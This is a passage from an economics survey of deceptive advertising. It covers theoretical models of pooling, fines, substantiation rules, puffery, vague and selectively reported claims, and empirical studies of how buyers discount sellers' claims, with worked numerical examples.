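The good seller could try to escape by changing his price. Piccolo and colleagues assume that the buyer would then take him for the bad seller, so he would have to cut his price by the full quality gap to keep her. This limits how high the common price can go. A bad seller who charges *p* sells half the time and earns (*p* − φ)/2 on average. By admitting that his product is bad and undercutting his rival, he could sell every time at *p* − Δ. He prefers to keep lying only if *p* is at most 2Δ − φ. The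 price must also cover his penalty and be no higher than the average value of the two products. Pooling is therefore possible at any price that satisfies

φ ≤ *p* ≤ min(*L* + Δ/2, 2Δ − φ).

The table applies this condition to products worth 2 and 4.

| Expected penalty φ | Possible pooling prices | Buyer's gain at the lowest price | Buyer's gain at the highest price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 3 | 3 | 0 |
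| 0.5 | 0.5 to 3 | 2.5 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 to 3 | 2 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 1.5 to 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 or more | sellers separate | 2 | 2 |

The model also requires *L* to be greater than Δ/2, so that the products are not too different. Values of 2 and 4 meet this condition, but values of 1 and 3 just miss it. With values of 1 and 3, the good seller would again charge 2 under separation. A product of unknown quality would also be worth 2 on average, so a buyer who could not tell the sellers apart would have no reason to buy at that price. A bad seller might then gain nothing by imitating the good one, even without a penalty. Separation becomes possible at every penalty level, and sellers earn more from it than from pooling at the lowest price, so a regulator cannot bring about that pooling through leniency alone. Piccolo and colleagues note that in such cases their policy would also need a price cap.

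### The lowest price or the highest

The argument for tolerating misleading claims depends on the lowest pooling price. At that price, the buyer does best when there is no penalty. Piccolo and colleagues acknowledge that, in this version of their model, she always does worse at the highest pooling price than under separation.

They expect the lowest price because a seller whose product looks the same as his rival's can win the sale by charging slightly less. This works only if the buyer does not take the lower price as a sign of bad quality. They suggest that a buyer who sees two claims at different prices, both high enough to cover the penalty, might think the sellers had failed to coordinate and that either could have made the mistake. But a buyer who worries about quality could just as reasonably distrust the cheaper product.

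The choice also determines whether a moderate penalty hurts or helps the buyer. A higher penalty raises the lowest possible price, since the bad seller must cover it. It can also lower the highest possible price, because it makes lying less profitable compared with undercutting. Increasing φ from 1 to 1.5 leaves the buyer 0.5 worse off if sellers charge the lowest price and 0.5 better off if they charge the highest.

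In another version of the model, the buyer realises that a claim must be true if the price is below φ, because a bad seller would lose money at that price. The good seller can now prove his quality by charging less than φ, and the lowest pooling price doubles to 2φ. With the same two products, pooling is impossible at penalties between 4/3 and 2. In one equilibrium at these penalties, both sellers charge φ but only the good one claims quality, so the buyer can identify his product and buys it. A penalty slightly above 4/3 therefore gives her a gain of almost 2.67 with no deception. She still does best with no penalty, but her gain is then only slightly higher, at 3.

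If one seller replaces the two in this model, tolerance no longer helps buyers. All buyers have the same taste, so a monopolist whose quality they cannot identify charges the full average value of 3 and leaves them no gain. Buyers do best with a penalty of 1. A good monopolist then charges 3 and a bad one charges 2, so buyers gain 0.5 on average. Piccolo and colleagues' case for tolerance therefore depends on competition, unlike Rhodes and Wilson's price effect.

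### Advertising that buyers may not see

Piccolo, Tedeschi and Ursino (2018), in *Deceptive Advertising with Rational Buyers*, consider goods whose quality stays hidden even after use, although a public authority may verify it. Their working paper of the same title (2015) covers goods whose quality buyers discover through use. In the working paper, sellers can spend more to raise the chance that an advertisement reaches the buyer, who cannot see how much they spend. If prices already reveal quality, neither seller advertises, because either could cut spending without changing what the buyer believes.

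When prices are equal, both sellers gain the same amount from reaching a buyer, but only the bad seller risks a penalty, so the good seller advertises more. If the buyer sees an advertisement from just one seller, that seller is more likely to be the good one. Advertising therefore gives her some information even when some of it is false.

For example, suppose a good seller's product is worth 5 to the buyer and a bad seller's is worth 1. Also suppose that an advertising campaign costs the square of its chance of reaching her, and that a false campaign carries an additional expected penalty of 0.5 times that chance. If both sellers charge 2, the good seller reaches her half the time and the bad seller a quarter of the time. She sees only the good seller's advertisement in 37.5% of cases and only the bad seller's in 12.5%. In the remaining 50%, she sees both or neither and chooses at random.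 She therefore gets the good product 62.5% of the time, and her expected gain is 1.5.

This pooling price satisfies the working paper's conditions. It is at least twice the penalty rate, the point where false advertising becomes profitable, and it is below the products' average value of 3. The quality gap is large enough that the bad seller would gain nothing by admitting his low quality and undercutting. Under separation, the good seller would charge 4 and the buyer would gain 1, so she is better off under pooling even though she is sometimes deceived. At any pooling price above 2.5, she would do better under separation.

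Unlike in the earlier model, separation here requires *L* to be less than Δ/2. In the example, the two sellers together take in 4 under separation and at most 3 under pooling. Under the working paper's formulas, separation yields more revenue than pooling with certain trade wherever both are possible. If sellers choose the more profitable outcome, as Piccolo and colleagues assume, they will separate even under a lenient regulator, which is a problem for the case for leniency. The published version, however, reports conditions under which sellers expect to earn more from pooling, and Piccolo and colleagues conclude that good firms might tolerate some deception by their rivals.

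The working paper also shows that the best penalty for the buyer can be lower than the best penalty for society, because the buyer ignores what sellers waste on advertising. This result assumes that sellers charge the highest pooling price. Leaving aside the cost of enforcement, a higher penalty still benefits the buyer in this case, because it reduces false advertising and tends to lower that price.

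### When good products cost more to make

Janssen and Roy reach a different conclusion about fines. In their model, good products cost more to make, neither seller knows the quality of the other's product, and both products could be good or both bad. Even a true claim costs money to communicate to buyers, because it may require an advertising campaign or certification.

Suppose again that a bad product is worth 2 and a good one 4, but the good one now costs 1 to make and the bad one costs nothing. Each seller is equally likely to have either, and communicating a claim costs 0.1. These figures are illustrative, and the results below are calculated from them using the paper's formulas.

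Without a fine, buyers cannot rely on sellers' claims, so they judge quality by price. A good seller charges 4 and a bad one charges between 1 and 2. When one seller is good and the other is bad, buyers choose the bad product, even though the good one would create more value after production costs. The bad seller must earn enough from these sales to have no reason to copy the good seller's high price. The good seller cannot attract buyers by charging less, because they would then think his product was bad.

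A fine lets a good seller lower his price without making buyers suspicious. If he makes a claim at the same time, buyers have reason to believe him, because a bad seller who copied him would risk the fine. The table compares the results.

| Expected penalty φ | Good seller's price | Product sold when one seller is good and one bad | Buyer surplus | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | bad | 0.50 | 2.25 |
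| 0.3 | 2.4 | bad | 1.70 | 2.15 |
| 1.4 or more | 1.5 to 2 | good | 2.25 | 2.65 |

At a penalty of 0.3, good sellers pay to communicate their quality, but buyers still choose the bad product when there is one of each. The spending is wasted because buyers learn nothing from the claims that they could not learn from prices. This explains why Janssen and Roy conclude that low fines are always worse for total welfare than no fines, even though buyers in the example benefit greatly from lower prices. Extremely small fines, below about 0.03 in this example, change nothing.

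A high fine prevents imitation even when bad sellers earn nothing. Buyers then choose a good product whenever one is available, and the extra value exceeds the cost of the claims. Truthful claims can add at most 0.5 per good seller, because a good seller faces a bad rival half the time and replacing the bad product with the good one creates 1 unit of extra value. If communicating a claim cost between 0.5 and 1.25, any fine large enough to change behaviour would therefore lower total welfare. Janssen and Roy find that high fines are worthwhile over a wider range of communication costs if high prices would otherwise keep some people from buying.

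Good sellers may also oppose fines for lying. When the fine rises from zero to 0.3, a bad seller's expected profit falls from 1 to 0.2 and a good seller's from 0.75 to 0.25, so both would lobby against the change. By contrast, the single seller in Rhodes and Wilson's model would want strict rules if he had to choose them before learning his quality.

### Which assumptions make the difference

Janssen and Roy attribute the false claims in Piccolo and colleagues' models to the assumptions that good and bad products cost the same to make and that buyers treat any unexpected price as a sign of bad quality. If good products cost more to make, their sellers can signal quality through price, as in Rhodes and Wilson's model. Pooling, in which buyers cannot tell good sellers from bad ones, then breaks down under the D1 criterion, which restricts what buyers can infer from an unexpected price.

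What sellers know about each other also affects how much buyers pay when quality is revealed. In Piccolo and colleagues' model, the good seller knows his rival is bad and can charge buyers for the whole difference in quality. In Janssen and Roy's model, a good seller may face another good one, so he often charges less. Buyers in the example therefore do best with a high fine.

The two groups also measure success differently. Piccolo and colleagues (2015) recommend no fine because this maximises the buyer's gain, but total welfare in their example is higher when the fine is large enough to eliminate deception. High fines are better for total welfare in both models when truthful claims are cheap.

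### When leniency makes sense

The case for leniency fits products that are mediocre at worst, sold by companies that undercut each other aggressively. It fits dangerous products badly.

Leniency helps buyers only if the price falls far enough. In the 2015 model, it must fall below half the quality gap. The best case is a price of zero, which just covers the model's production costs of zero. Companies that have to recover large development costs cannot charge so little for long. This can be a problem for any product, dangerous or not, but developing and testing a safe product is often expensive.

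The case for leniency also depends on the bad product still being worth having. Piccolo and colleagues assume that it is, but some products do their users more harm than good. If the bad product in their example were worth −2 and the good one still 4, a buyer who could not tell them apart would expect a value of 1 and refuse to pay the good seller's price of 4. Separation would be possible without any fine and would earn the sellers 4 between them, compared with at most 1 under pooling. Leniency would therefore be unlikely to produce the low prices that were supposed to justify it. If the sellers did pool, half of all purchases would harm the buyer. If the bad product were worth −5, the average value would be negative and nobody would buy from sellers they could not tell apart, as in Akerlof's market for used cars.

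Dangerous products can also harm people other than the buyer, which further weakens the case for leniency. In the example with products worth 2 and 4, complete tolerance gains the buyer at most 1, and half of the products sold are bad. If each bad product also did damage of 2 to other people, the expected damage would be 1 per sale, enough to cancel her gain.

Both models take quality as given, but leniency can also remove the reason to improve a product, as it does in Rhodes and Wilson's model. In Piccolo and colleagues' model, a good seller earns no more than a bad one when there is no penalty and the price is zero. In the Janssen and Roy example, a bad seller earns more than a good one when there is no fine. Janssen and Roy warn that very high fines can discourage investment in quality too, because they make competition so intense that good sellers may not recover the cost of that investment.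 In their example, a good seller earns about 0.65 when the penalty is just below 1.4 but 0.4 when it is higher, while a bad seller earns nothing in either case. The best fine for encouraging investment may therefore be slightly lower than the one that maximises welfare when quality is fixed.

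## Untested, vague and selectively reported claims

In the models so far, a dishonest seller knows that his product is bad and says that it is good. Sellers can also mislead buyers in other ways. A seller may not know whether his claim is true, because he never tested the product. He may word the claim so loosely that nobody can prove it false, or run many tests and publish only the ones that went well. A penalty for provably false statements is much less effective against such claims.

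### Claims that the seller has not tested

Corts (2013), in *Prohibitions on False and Unsubstantiated Claims*, models a seller who knows only the chance that his product is high-quality but can pay for a test that reveals its quality. An early draft, *Inducing Information Provision through Competition Policy* (Corts, 2009), sets out the mathematics. Some sellers know that their product is bad, and the rest have a chance *g* that it is good. Buyers cannot see whether a seller ran the test, but a regulator who investigates can see whether he did and what he found. The expected penalty is φ for a false claim, as before, and *u* for claiming high quality without a test that confirmed it.

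Suppose the keenest buyer would pay up to 20 for a low-quality product and up to 40 for a high-quality one, and each price increase of 1 loses the seller one customer. The seller earns 100 if buyers think his product is low-quality and 400 if they think it is high-quality, a difference of 300. He is 90% sure his product is high-quality, and testing it costs 10. These figures are illustrative, and the results follow from Corts's formulas.

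Suppose the penalty φ is 300, equal to the whole gain from a false claim, and no rule bans untested claims. If buyers believed every claim, a seller who made one without testing would earn 400, with a one-in-ten chance of losing 300, or 370 on average. If he tested first, he would earn 400 nine times in ten and 100 once in ten, minus 10 for the test, or 360 on average. A bad test result would reduce his earnings by 300, the same amount as the penalty, so he would do better to skip the test and save the 10.

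In general, when buyers believe claims, he tests only if

*c* ≤ *u* + (1 − *g*)(φ − *G*),

where *c* is the cost of the test and *G* is the gain from being believed. The test must also cost no more than *gG*, or he would rather say nothing. Without a penalty for untested claims, φ has to reach 400 before the seller in the example tests. A seller who is 99% sure will not test until φ reaches 1,300, because he hardly expects to pay it. But however sure he is of his product, he knows that he has not tested it. If φ is 300, adding a *u* of just over 10 makes both sellers test. It should also work on a seller whose confidence is misplaced.

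Discounting gives buyers some protection when sellers don't test. With φ at 300 and *u* at zero, the model has an equilibrium in which the seller who is 90% sure their product is good makes the claim without testing, while sellers who know their product is bad keep quiet. Buyers correctly treat the claim as 90% likely to be true. They pay the right price on average, but one in ten of the products they buy this way is bad, and no one has found out which.

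### When a ban on untested claims does harm

The test benefits society because a seller with a proven good product sells more of it, and one with a proven bad product sells less. In the example, this adds 13.5 to the combined gains of buyers and seller, so the test is worth running only if it costs less than that. But a large enough penalty for untested claims would make the seller pay up to 270 for the test. If it cost more than 270, he would drop the claim, and buyers would not even learn that he was 90% sure.

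*Finite Optimal Penalties for False Advertising* (Corts, 2014) concludes that even penalties for false claims should be limited, and that a regulator should tolerate some false claims, because it can be better for sellers to reveal how confident they are than to pay to find out the truth. A companion article, *The social value of information on product quality* (Corts, 2014), likewise finds that coarse, cheap information is sometimes preferable to precise, expensive information.

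This argument is weaker for dangerous products. For a seller who is 99% sure, the test in the example is worth only about 1.5, since it would almost certainly confirm what he already thinks. But if the bad version would do 10,000 worth of damage, a test that keeps it off the market is worth about 100. The case for leaving confident sellers alone also depends on buyers discounting untested claims correctly. Corts doubts that real buyers are that sophisticated, and thinks the case for compulsory testing is stronger if they aren't.

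### The American substantiation rule

American law has a counterpart to the second penalty. *Substantiation* is a legal duty to hold adequate evidence before making a claim, so an advertiser who writes "tests prove" must already have the tests. According to *The Pfizer Reasonable Basis Test*, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) warned in its Pfizer decision that an advertising claim made without a "reasonable basis" breaks the law even if it is true. The FTC (1984) later explained in a policy statement that failing to hold such a basis is itself deceptive, because buyers assume that sellers have grounds for their factual claims.

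The amount of evidence the FTC requires depends on the type of claim and product, the consequences if the claim is false, the benefits if it is true, the cost of gathering evidence and what experts consider reasonable. The FTC can therefore demand less where testing would cost more than it is worth, the situation that worries Corts. *Time to Reform FTC Advertising Regulation*, published by the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, argues for this kind of weighing. It says that advertisements about the health benefits of cereals taught the public a good deal about food and would have done little harm had they been wrong. That reasoning does not support untested safety claims about products that can injure people.

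The FTC says that suing is often inappropriate if later evidence proves an untested claim true, although the seller has still broken the law. This weakens the rule against untested claims for the confident sellers it was supposed to reach, because they expect later evidence to prove them right and can therefore discount the penalty.

In Canada, companies have argued in court that a separate ban on untested claims needlessly restricts free speech because false claims are already illegal. Corts reports that this defence succeeded in a 2006 case and failed in a 2008 case, in which he testified for the government. His model supports the government's side, but readers can check the algebra.

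A regulator can enforce a substantiation rule by checking the seller's test records and their dates, without establishing whether the product is good. This is a great advantage with credence goods. Corts adds that shifting the burden of proof to the seller may make cases cheaper to bring, which would raise the expected penalty for a given fine.

### Vague claims and the law of puffery

In Corts's model, the seller either claims high quality or doesn't, but he points out that a real seller can also make a weaker claim. A weedkiller maker who is unsure that the product kills 80% of weeds can say that it kills 60%, which impresses buyers less but is more likely to be true. Or the maker can give no figure and call the product "powerful".

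American law calls vague boasts *puffery* and generally does not punish them, because it assumes that no reasonable buyer relies on them. Jolly (2000), in *Pizza Hut, Inc. versus Papa John's International, Inc*, applied this to the slogan "Better Ingredients. Better Pizza." A jury had found the slogan misleading, and the trial court had awarded Pizza Hut $467,619.75, but the appeals court reversed the judgment. A seller is liable only for a specific and measurable claim that someone could prove false, and "better" on its own is not one. The slogan did make misleading factual claims when it appeared beside comparisons of the two chains' sauce and dough, but Pizza Hut had not proved that these claims influenced anyone's choice of pizza.

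Courts also treat some safety claims as puffery. In *"higher standard of safety" is puffery even as to child car seats*, Tushnet (2026) describes a New York case about an infant seat whose maker advertised a "higher standard of safety" and German engineering. The maker later recalled the seat because a pin that anchored the harness tended to break. The court dismissed the buyer's complaint because the safety claims were too vague. Three months later, in *safety claims aren't vague in context of child car seats*, Tushnet (2026) reported the opposite result for another brand. That maker had said that its testing went beyond what the law required and that independent laboratories regularly tested its products. The court thought a reasonable buyer could take this as a statement of fact.

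The second maker exposed itself to a lawsuit by telling buyers more. If courts punish specific claims and excuse vague ones, a careful seller with something to hide will be vague. *Shaping of Information Flow in Law and Life* (Allenbach and Zeckhauser, 2026) warns more generally that legal boundaries of this kind create new opportunities for strategic behaviour.

A rational buyer who knew that a phrase was legally safe would ignore it, because any seller could use it without risk. But it is hard to tell which phrases are safe, and parents buying a car seat can hardly be expected to know when even judges disagree. Tushnet (2026) notes that judges have been divided over Uber's safety slogans, one of which promised "the safest rides on the road". Some thought that such a comparison with other ways of travelling could be checked, while others dismissed it as boasting.

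The FTC is somewhat less lenient toward sellers who make vague claims. It generally ignores exaggerations that ordinary consumers do not take seriously, but it refused to excuse an advertiser who had called a television antenna an "electronic miracle" (FTC, 1983). If reasonable buyers interpret a claim in several ways and one of those interpretations is false, the seller is liable for it. To apply this test, a regulator has to find out how buyers understand the claim, which may require a survey.

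### Choosing how vague to be

*Vague lies and lax standards of proof* (Drugov and Troya-Martinez, 2018) models a seller who chooses how much to exaggerate and how vague to be. Neither he nor the buyer knows in advance how well the product will suit her. His advice equals the product's true value to her plus an error. He secretly sets the average error, called the bias, and openly sets how widely the error varies, called the noise. A rational buyer subtracts the bias she expects and gives noisier advice less weight. If the product's value has standard deviation σ across buyers and the error has standard deviation η, the weight is σ²/(σ² + η²). Naive buyers take the advice at face value.

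Buyers discover the product's value by using it. An authority then surveys some of them, compares what the seller told each one with what she got, and averages the differences. It convicts the seller of bias only if the average difference is too large to be plausibly due to chance, and it fines him the estimated amount of bias. It does not punish noise in his claims, since some vagueness is unavoidable and may come from incompetent sales staff.

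In this model, noise makes bias harder to prove, but when the authority does convict, the estimated bias and therefore the fine tend to be larger. A moderate amount of noise minimizes the seller's expected fine, and that amount increases with the bias, so bigger exaggerations are vaguer. Without a fine, a seller who could exaggerate only up to some limit would do so as clearly as possible, because rational buyers give more weight to precise advice.

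The next table applies the formulas to a market in which σ is 10, a quarter of buyers are naive and the authority surveys 25 people. The first column shows the risk the authority accepts of convicting an unbiased seller. This risk falls from top to bottom, so the standard of proof rises.

| Risk of convicting an unbiased seller | Bias | Noise | Weight a rational buyer gives the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
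| 10% | 1.07 | 6.9 | 68% |
| 5% | 1.56 | 12.8 | 38% |
| 2.5% | 2.65 | 26.0 | 13% |

When the authority demands stronger proof, the seller exaggerates more and becomes much vaguer. Surveying 100 people instead of 25 would halve the bias in each row but leave the noise unchanged.

Rational buyers expect the bias and subtract it, so they don't overpay, while naive buyers overpay by the full bias. But at the bottom of the table, advice that could have helped rational buyers choose is nearly useless, and they almost ignore it. They lose nothing from this in the main version of the model, because the seller charges each buyer exactly what she thinks the product is worth. Drugov and Troya-Martinez acknowledge that if buyers disliked risk or the price were fixed, noise would matter and the authority should accept weaker proof.

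A European Commission study of investment advice found both tactics together. Advisers told mystery shoppers that a product was low-risk but often did not explain what that meant.

The authority in this model needs to know what each buyer heard and what the product proved to be worth to them. Buyers can report what a phone contract was worth, but not what protection against a rare accident was worth, so for safety claims the authority would need accident records or its own tests. In the model, the authority can also convict a vague seller if his errors consistently favour him, whereas a real court that calls a claim puffery ends the case before anyone measures the errors.

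### Publishing only the good tests

A seller can also mislead with test results that are specific and true. Suppose an unsafe product passes a given test with probability 0.3. It fails all five of five independent tests with probability 0.7⁵, or about 0.17, so it passes at least one with probability about 0.83. The seller can then publish a pass and omit the failures.

Suppose also that a safe product passes each test with probability 0.8 and that half of all products are safe. If every seller runs the same number of tests and publishes one pass if he gets any, Bayes' rule gives these results:

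| Tests each seller runs | Unsafe products with a pass to publish | Buyer's belief that a product with a published pass is safe |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 73% |
| 2 | 51% | 65% |
| 5 | 83% | 55% |
| 10 | 97% | 51% |

A buyer who assumes that the published test was the only one will be 73% sure that the product is safe, when she should be 55% sure. If she saw all five results and four were failures, she would put the chance that it was safe below 2%.

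When buyers know how many tests a seller ran, he gains nothing by hiding the failures. If a buyer knows that he ran five and sees one pass, she will conclude that he failed the other four, because he would have shown her any other passes. This unravelling, described earlier, doesn't happen when the number of tests is hidden, because a seller who ran one test and passed looks the same as one who ran five and passed once. If she thinks that half of sellers run one test and half run five, her belief after a published pass should be 61%, which is right on average but too high for the sellers who ran five.

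A buyer can judge a published pass better by considering what a test costs. In a simple model, sellers know their own quality and can secretly repeat the test until they pass. A published pass is worth 100 to a seller if buyers trust it completely, and proportionally less if they don't. Sellers without a pass earn nothing extra. An unsafe product needs 3.3 attempts on average to pass, and a safe one needs 1.25.

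If a test costs 6, an unsafe seller spends about 20 on average to get a pass worth at least 50, so every seller gets one and buyers learn nothing from it. If the test costs 24, he has to spend about 80. Not all unsafe sellers will do this, because a pass would be worth only 50 if they all had one. In equilibrium, one unsafe seller in four gets a pass, and buyers are 80% sure that a product with a pass is safe. If the test costs between 30 and 80, only safe sellers try to get a pass. The cost of repeated failure thus plays the same role as the expected penalty in Rhodes and Wilson's model and leads to the same three outcomes of pooling, semi-pooling and separation.

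A pass therefore means little if the test is easy to repeat and leaves no record. This matters most where sellers choose and run their own tests, as AI developers often do with safety tests. The calculation assumes that each attempt is independent. If a product that fails once nearly always fails again, repeating the same test helps the seller little, and he has to look for an easier one.

A substantiation rule only partly solves the problem, because a seller whose product passed one test and failed four can still cite the pass. Doing so may be illegal. The FTC's 1983 statement treats a claim that is not literally misleading as deceptive if it creates a false belief that the missing information would have prevented. But the FTC can apply this standard to the seller only if it finds out about the failures.

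Making sellers publish every result can weaken their incentive to test. Corts describes two models, by Farrell (1986) and by Matthews and Postlewaite (1985), in which compulsory disclosure has this effect and may prevent unravelling. If sellers must reveal bad results, a seller who reveals nothing has presumably run no tests, so buyers no longer have reason to treat silence as bad news. The seller can then avoid the risk of failing by not testing. Allenbach and Zeckhauser similarly argue that, in law generally, people who are liable for what they know may choose not to learn it.

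Requiring sellers who claim a product is safe both to test it and to disclose every result should work better than either requirement alone. Sellers could still run informal trials until they were sure of passing, and only then run an official test. A regulator would therefore need to know how many times a seller had tried, including abandoned attempts, and could learn this reliably only if sellers had to register each test before seeing its result.

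## How far real buyers discount claims

In most of these models, buyers know roughly how often sellers lie, and they discount claims by the right amount. It is hard to tell whether real buyers do the same, because complete trust and the right amount of trust often lead to the same purchase. In the earlier market, where one unsafe seller in five lies, a naive buyer who hears a safety claim is certain that the product is safe, and a rational buyer is 83% sure. The claim makes both more willing to buy, and both lose interest if they learn that it was false.

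An increase in sales after a claim shows only that buyers did not ignore it. To show that buyers trust claims too much, a researcher must also find out how often the claims are true. Another test is whether buyers become more suspicious when sellers have more reason to lie, since naive buyers would not.

### Sales after a regulator stops a false claim

Rao and Wang (2015), in *Demand for "Healthy" Products*, studied four products whose makers had to drop health claims under settlements with the FTC. Kellogg's had said its Frosted Mini-Wheats cereal improved children's attentiveness by nearly 20%. Dannon had said its Activia yoghurt relieved irregularity and its DanActive drink helped people avoid colds and flu. The maker of Airborne, a supplement, had promised that it protected against colds. Buyers can hardly check such claims even after years of use.

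Rao and Wang studied the purchases of a panel of 40,000 to 60,000 American households between 2004 and 2012. They estimated how households chose between brands, allowing for prices and advertising, and compared each product's revenue in the month of the FTC's order with its revenue four months later.

| Product | Fall in monthly revenue | Fall as a share of average monthly revenue |
|---|---|---|
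| Activia | $3.82 million | 12% |
| DanActive | $0.40 million | 16% |
| Frosted Mini-Wheats | $3.51 million | 28% |
| Airborne | $3.63 million | 67% |

Comparison products that shoppers were unlikely to buy instead, such as a hot cereal and a brand of pudding, showed no similar drop. The falls were also steeper than earlier dips in sales that Rao and Wang picked as a check. The evidence for Activia is weaker than for the others because its competitor Yoplait, which was under no such order, lost even more market share. Rao and Wang suggest that the bad news may have hurt Yoplait too because it appeals to similar customers.

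These studies cannot show how much of each fall came from removing the claim and how much from the news that it was false. This matters because even buyers who had ignored the claim may react to that news. Under pooling, for example, the claim leaves a buyer's estimate of the chance that the product is good at 50%, but a regulator's announcement that the product is bad lowers it to zero.

Buyers' response when a claim first appeared is therefore more informative, but Rao and Wang could observe it only for Frosted Mini-Wheats. Kellogg's introduced the attentiveness claim in January 2008 without changing the recipe. While the claim ran, the cereal's market share rose by about 0.12 percentage points a month. After the order, it fell most sharply among households that had not bought the cereal before the claim appeared. Some buyers evidently took the claim seriously, unless the advertising would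 have attracted them regardless of its content. But rational new buyers would also have given the claim some weight, and more than regular customers, who already knew why they liked the cereal.

Rao and Wang estimate that the claim brought in $105 million in extra revenue over 32 months, if it caused the whole temporary gain in market share. Kellogg's later agreed to a $4 million fund to settle a class action. A penalty of that size would not deter a seller who expected such a gain, whether or not customers were naive.

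### Snow reports and suspicious skiers

Ski resorts publish daily reports of fresh snow, and they have more incentive to exaggerate at weekends, when more people are free to choose a resort at short notice. *Wintertime for Deceptive Advertising?* (Zinman and Zitzewitz, 2016) compares government snowfall data with 56,402 reports from 437 resorts in the United States and Canada, covering four seasons from 2004 to 2008.

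Resorts reported an average of 1.40 inches of new snow a day, while a government model estimated 1.22. This gap does not prove exaggeration, because resorts may be on unusually snowy mountains. But resorts also reported 0.24 inches (about 22%) more on weekend days than on weekdays, and snow does not fall more heavily at weekends. In the government estimates, the weekend difference was 0.07 inches, too small to distinguish from chance. Controlling for those estimates reduced the resorts' weekend effect to between 0.17 and 0.18 inches.

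Most resorts seem to have been fairly honest. The typical weekend effect was close to zero, and perhaps 10% to 15% of resorts exaggerated by half an inch or more. The effect was about 0.14 inches larger at resorts with slopes for experts, who care most about fresh snow, and about 0.15 inches larger at resorts without a money-back guarantee. Both estimates are only weakly significant. It was unclear whether competition made resorts more honest.

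Nelson's reasoning implies that ski resorts should gain little by exaggerating how much snow they have, because skiers see the snow as soon as they arrive and many of them come back every year. If exaggeration persists even here, it can presumably persist in markets where buyers never find out the truth.

The skiers, however, do not appear to have been naive. Naive skiers would have trusted resorts' snow reports as much at weekends as on weekdays. In an earlier version of the study, Zinman and Zitzewitz (2012) examined visits to resort websites before 10 a.m. by people living within 150 miles. Visits more than doubled for each extra inch of snow in the government data and rose by 61% for each extra inch in the resort's own report. At weekends, people responded just as strongly to the government's figures but did not respond to the resorts' reports.

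This is good evidence that buyers take incentives into account, but it doesn't show that they discount by the right amount. Since most resorts were roughly honest, weekend reports still contained information, and skiers who ignored them completely were too suspicious. Skiers did not clearly discount more at the kinds of resort that exaggerated most. Website visits are also an imperfect measure of demand, because someone who doubts a report may visit the site to check it. In the 2016 version, Zinman and Zitzewitz say that without daily data on prices or sales they cannot measure how demand responded.

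Zinman and Zitzewitz mention two possible reasons why resorts exaggerated to people who did not believe them. One is that audiences expect some exaggeration and allow for it. If skiers subtract a quarter of an inch from every weekend report, a resort that reports honestly looks worse than it is, so it has a reason to exaggerate too. This would explain exaggeration by every resort better than exaggeration by a minority. The other possible reason is that lying brought in slightly more customers and cost almost nothing.

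In January 2009, the website SkiReport.com added a feature to its iPhone application that let skiers post their own reports from the slopes. In the 2012 version of their paper, Zinman and Zitzewitz estimate that weekend exaggeration then fell by 0.22 to 0.27 inches at resorts with good phone reception, relative to other resorts, which is about as large as the original weekend effect. They later called the result "merely suggestive", because resorts with good reception may differ in other ways and because technologies such as webcams were spreading at the same time. The feature relied on skiers sharing what they could see for themselves, so a similar one would do little to check a claim about attentiveness or rare accidents.

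### Weight-loss products

People who take pills and powders that promise weight loss may not know whether the product worked, because they often diet at the same time and people respond differently. *The Effect of Deceptive Advertising on Consumption of the Advertised Good* (Cawley, Eisenberg and Avery, 2013) combined surveys of about 59,000 women and 47,000 men from 2000 to 2007 with the advertisements in the magazines they read and the television programmes they watched. Coders marked an advertisement as deceptive if it contained any of seven claims that the FTC considers scientifically impossible, such as the claim that users will lose substantial weight however much they eat.

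Advertisers target people who already want to lose weight, so simply comparing people who saw more advertisements with those who saw fewer would be misleading. Cawley and colleagues therefore accounted for which magazines and programmes each person followed, and relied partly on changes in advertising over time. In *Cosmopolitan*, for example, the deceptive share of weight-loss advertisements varied between 0% and 68% from year to year. They concluded that advertising did not, overall, make people more likely to use the products, and that manufacturers were presumably competing for each other's customers.

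That conclusion fits buyers who see through the claims, but it also fits naive buyers who switch to whichever brand promises most. It is also not very secure. In an earlier version from the same year, Cawley, Avery and Eisenberg (2013) reported that women who had seen more deceptive advertising were less likely to use the products and men were more likely to. The survey asked about these products only if people said they were watching their diet. It also measured weight badly, since 5.6% of the women reported being obese when the national figure was about a third. This makes it harder to rule out that advertisers had targeted the people most likely to buy.

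Cawley and colleagues also cite surveys in which about half of Americans wrongly believed that the government must approve such products as safe and effective before they are sold. Someone who believes this will hardly discount the advertisements, which would be reasonable if the belief were true. Because the mistake is about the law, general advice to be sceptical of sellers may not correct it.

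According to the Food and Drug Law Institute's *The Hundred Years War* (2026), companies still sell older weight-loss ingredients such as garcinia cambogia and green tea extract, despite years of disappointed customers. They also market newer products as enhancers of GLP-1, the hormone that the latest prescription weight-loss drugs imitate. The institute suggests that people who have repeatedly failed to lose weight may be especially vulnerable to such claims. It expects the approved drugs to draw some customers away from doubtful substitutes, although not everyone can afford the drugs.

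### Baseball cards, missing labels and disguised advertisements

A baseball card's value depends heavily on its condition, which buyers cannot inspect in an online auction. Professional graders can assess it, but many sellers offer ungraded cards and describe the condition themselves. Zinman and Zitzewitz report that Jin and Kato (2006) audited such claims on eBay and found exaggeration. Jin and Kato also studied how the claims affected demand and prices. Rao and Wang cite the study as an example of quality claims misleading buyers.

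An audit reveals the true quality of the products behind a claim, which sales figures alone cannot show. A researcher can then check whether buyers pay more for boldly described cards than those cards are worth on average, which rational buyers would not do.

Buyers can also go wrong when a seller says nothing. In the theory of unravelling, buyers treat silence as bad news, so a seller gains little by hiding a poor result. Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026), in *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market for Lemons?*, review research on this and conclude that unravelling is often incomplete. For instance, makers of healthier foods tend to disclose nutritional information voluntarily, while makers of less healthy foods often do not, and demand shifts when a law makes everyone disclose. The shift suggests that shoppers had not already assumed the worst about unlabelled food, though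 some shift would be rational even if they had, because compulsory labels also separate moderately unhealthy products from very unhealthy ones.

Discounting also depends on knowing who is making the claim. Chicago Booth Review's *When Marketers Fudge Facts, Consumers Are Taken In* describes a later study by Anita Rao of websites that imitated independent news reports to sell products such as acai cleanses. The FTC had shut down 150 of these sites, run by 10 companies. Rao found that the sites changed readers' beliefs about the products and cost some readers money. Even readers who discount sellers' claims could have been misled, because they might not apply the same discount to what looks like independent journalism.

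### Choosing between good and bad AI systems

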